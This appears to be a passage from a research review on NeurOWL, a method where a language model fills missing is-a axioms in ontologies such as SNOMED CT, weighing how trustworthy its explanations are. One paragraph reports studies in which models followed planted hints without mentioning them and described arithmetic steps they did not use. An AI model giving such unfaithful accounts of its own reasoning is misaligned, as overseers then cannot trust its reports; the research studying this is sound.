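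Some reasons scored as wrong may be correct. The answer key for SNOMED CT was the December 2023 version, released before the editors made osteoarthritis a subtype of arthritis. By that key, {K1, J} would count as right and {N, K4} as wrong, although today's editors would accept both. The audit covered the false relations but not the bridge concepts, so the share of such cases is unknown.

Asking a model for its reasons after it had answered worked even worse. In one comparison, Qwen first decided whether A ⊑ B was true and then chose the bridge concepts from a list of A's parents and B's children. On SNOMED CT with the random set, its strict explanation score was 0.343, about half of NeurOWL's. For "has some" statements, it was 0.008.

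### Does such a chain explain anything?

An explanation such as {N, K4} could answer two different questions. A doctor who wants to know why knee osteoarthritis is a joint disease needs true premises, while a developer may want to know why the program reached that conclusion, and so needs the premises it actually used, even if they are false.

Both need a valid argument, and a reasoner can check validity mechanically. But a program that may add premises can easily make an argument valid. The false axiom F, that everything with a knee joint as its site is an arthritis, would also give a valid proof here. After a direct check, the "proof" only restates the conclusion.

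It is harder to establish whether a predicted axiom is true. In *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, Li and Song (2026) prove that no rule using only the recorded evidence can accept every true unrecorded claim and reject every false one. If two worlds have identical records but the claim is true in only one of them, the rule gets the same input in both, so it must give the same verdict and be wrong in one. Better search or a better embedding does not help, because the records contain nothing that distinguishes the two worlds.

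NeurOWL avoids this limit because its language model has learned from text outside the ontology. However, any support for N comes from that training, and the explanation does not show it. A doctor can ask the editors about K4, but for N has only the model's "yes" answer.

The developer's question has been studied mostly for chains of thought, the steps that a language model writes out before its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out conditions under which such steps faithfully explain the answer:

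- Changing a step should be able to change the answer.
- The answer must depend on the stated steps, not on something else.
- The steps must include every factor that was critical to the answer.
- The steps should follow the rules of correct reasoning. The paper treats this condition less strictly, because a model can reason badly and report it truthfully.

Models often fail to meet these conditions. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers put a suggested answer into the question. The models usually adopted it and wrote a justification for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a kind of lookup table, but when asked how, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. These models are now old, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning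 that tests with suggested answers can overstate the problem.

NeurOWL improves on a free-form chain of thought in one respect. Its bridge concepts are part of the procedure rather than a later justification, so an accepted bridge is what caused the program to stop and answer yes. The bridges also change answers. In one case, the model rejected a relation about a valve in the tear duct when asked directly. NeurOWL then found a parent concept whose name included the valve's location, and the model accepted the link from that parent. On SNOMED CT with the random set, the direct check alone scored 0.773, while the whole program scored 0.968.

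Even so, an explanation from NeurOWL can fail the first condition. The program used N, but the answer did not depend on it, because if the model had rejected N, the program would have gone on to J and still answered yes.

The explanation also omits why the model accepted N. The prompt for the children of B begins with the original question, whether A is a B, and presents the candidates as subclasses of B. A model that already classifies knee osteoarthritis as a joint disease could therefore accept N partly because it leads to that conclusion, much as the models in the experiment worked back from a planted answer. Asking about N without mentioning joint disease would test this, but Yang and colleagues report no such test.

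Evidence from knowledge graphs suggests that the displayed path is often not the source of the answer. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) deleted facts from a graph and tested programs that fill in missing facts while they answer questions. On one set of questions, with facts deleted with a probability of 40%, the program GoG answered 118 of 300 correctly. In 30.5% of those cases, no path through the graph led to the answer, even with the program's added facts, and the language model had supplied the answer itself.

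### When a language model writes the proof

A language model can also write the whole proof. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, gave several models a conclusion and a shuffled list of axioms from real ontologies, and asked them to pick the relevant axioms, simplify them and derive the conclusion step by step. GPT-o4-mini did best. When half of the axioms were irrelevant, 80% of its correctly formatted derivations for SNOMED CT were right in every step. With 20 irrelevant axioms for each relevant one, the share fell to 56%.

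The researchers then removed one to four necessary axioms. GPT-o4-mini could still tell whether the list was sufficient, with an F1 score of about 0.93. But its performance at picking out the relevant axioms that remained, which show what the ontology does contribute to the conclusion, fell by up to 38% as more were removed. The study did not test whether the model could name the missing axiom.

This is a reason to leave the recorded part of an explanation to a reasoner, as NeurOWL does. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) takes a similar approach for knowledge graphs, warning that a language model which generates missing facts may invent evidence. In its system, an embedding learned from the graph proposes missing links, and the language model only chooses among them. The system outperformed comparable methods on incomplete graphs with several language models, which suggests that a stronger model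 alone does not supply the missing evidence. The proposed links are still predictions, and an explanation should present them as such.

### How doubt builds up over several steps

An explanation with k predicted axioms depends on all of them being true. If each is true with probability p and their errors are independent, the probability that all are true is pᵏ. Li and Song use the same product for the chance that a system retrieves every fact it needs, but warn that real failures are correlated. Without independence, the probability that all k axioms are true can be anywhere from max(0, 1 − k(1 − p)) to p.

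| Predicted axioms | Each 90% likely, independent | Each 90% likely, any dependence | Each 80% likely, independent | Each 80% likely, any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 80–90% | 64% | 60–80% |
| 3 | 73% | 70–90% | 51% | 40–80% |
| 5 | 59% | 50–90% | 33% | 0–80% |

In NeurOWL the same language model judges every step, so its errors are likely to be correlated. A model that is wrong about osteoarthritis could make the same mistake for the knee, the hip and every other joint. Any single chain may then be more likely to be correct than the product of its step probabilities suggests, but the errors are concentrated in one part of the ontology.

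These figures describe the whole chain and are only a lower limit on the probability of the conclusion, which can be true even if a step is false. For example, knee osteoarthritis would still be a joint disease if N were false. A high probability for the answer therefore gives little assurance that the reasons given for it are true.

Finer steps make an explanation more informative but can also make it more likely to be wrong. In the nasopharynx example, each round replaces a vague claim with a more specific one that implies it, and the specific claim cannot be more probable than the vague one. The finer explanation may still be worth having, because an expert can quickly judge a claim such as "this carcinoma is a primary malignant neoplasm".

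Small errors also add up when no single step looks wrong. Vasilevsky, Toro and colleagues (2025), in *Mondo*, start from Refsum disease, a rare inherited disorder, and follow the links between entries treated as equivalent in five disease vocabularies. Many links are slightly imprecise, so after several of them the chain has merged adult Refsum disease with infantile Refsum disease, Zellweger syndrome and other distinct conditions. The Mondo disease ontology separates these conditions in a single hierarchy.

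### Marking what is predicted

The simplest remedy is to label predicted axioms. Aleksander and colleagues describe how the Gene Ontology already labels its statements about genes with evidence codes that distinguish experimental results from inferences. "IEA" marks a computed statement, and "IBA" marks one that curators inferred from related genes and reviewed. Users can filter by code. An analysis of human genes that used only IBA statements returned far fewer terms than one that used all statements, but still found the relevant ones. OWL lets editors attach notes to individual axioms, so they could label predicted is-a relations the same way.

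Conclusions that depend on a predicted axiom also need the label. To find them, a program can keep predicted axioms in a separate file and run the reasoner once without them and once with them. Conclusions from the first run need no warning, because they hold whether or not the predictions are correct. Any that appear only in the second run depend on a prediction. In the knee ontology, with M as the only prediction, the second run would add the five is-a relations that depend on it. But a closed-world query, such as a search for patients without arthritis, would return fewer patients once M was added, so its result would need a warning too.

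A more detailed label can record the kind of doubt. In *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026), an AI assistant turned two published genetics papers into structured records. It flagged mappings it judged unreliable as "ai_uncertainty" and judgements without explicit support in the text as "ai_assumption". A curator then reviewed every assertion and checked whether the flags were appropriate. These flags give a reviewer much more information than NeurOWL's yes-or-no label, but the assistant can flag only the doubts it recognises. The curator was also an expert in genomic data, not human genetics, and was therefore better able to check a record against the paper than to judge whether the paper was right.

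### Asking for a source

Another remedy is to require a source for each predicted step. Kang and colleagues tested how many correct facts this requirement would reject. They had deleted the facts themselves, so they knew which of the facts the programs added were correct. Even after an exhaustive search of 6,040 Wikipedia articles, 76% to 96% of the correct facts had no supporting passage. The lack of a source was therefore very weak evidence against a fact.

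Their own program, TGComplete, admits a fact only if it finds supporting text, which it stores for later checks. In the tests with 40% deletion, 15% to 21% of the facts it admitted matched deleted ones, compared with 3% to 14% for GoG, which admits whatever its language model generates. But 24% to 50% of the facts TGComplete rejected were correct. The two programs answered questions about equally well, mainly because over 90% of their correct answers did not depend on any unsupported fact.

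Requiring a source improves the explanations more than the answers, but the improvement is limited. Two people who checked 120 answers without knowing which program had produced them could verify only 6.7% of TGComplete's and 5.0% of GoG's. The study looked for support in single Wikipedia passages and used a small language model, so better sources might narrow the gap.

General axioms such as M may be easier to find in a textbook than facts about particular people and places. But sources can become outdated, as those giving the wear-and-tear account of osteoarthritis did, and a program that relied on them could have cited a source for rejecting M. If each axiom is stored with its reference, an editor can at least find every axiom based on the old account.

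### Confirmation by an expert

NeurOWL does not require anyone to confirm its axioms. Yang and colleagues mention a related 2026 method, by Zhao and colleagues, that adds verification by human experts. Such a check works only if the expert judges the right statement. An expert who sees only the conclusion, that knee osteoarthritis is a joint disease, will approve it without learning that the program relied on N. An expert who sees N may approve it and leave M missing. The most useful statement to check is that osteoarthritis in general is an arthritis, but NeurOWL's search may never reach it.

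Showing both {N, K4} and {K1, J} would also help. The expert could then confirm the answer through J and deal with the disputed relation separately. NeurOWL stops at its first success, so it would have to keep searching to find the alternative.

Reviewers can't check everything, and AI agents are taking over part of the work. *AI semantics for biomedical data integration* reports that agents outperformed human curators on routine tasks, and suggests that this frees experts for harder decisions. But its method treats existing ontologies as ground truth, an assumption the paper acknowledges becomes doubtful once language models help write ontologies.

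The knee example shows how a predicted axiom could come to be treated as ground truth. If an editor adds N to the ontology without marking it as a prediction, the next time a doctor asks whether knee osteoarthritis is a joint disease, NeurOWL's first step succeeds and returns {N, K4} as an ordinary justification, with no sign that a language model proposed N. Anyone who later uses that ontology as the answer key for a test would also count N as correct.
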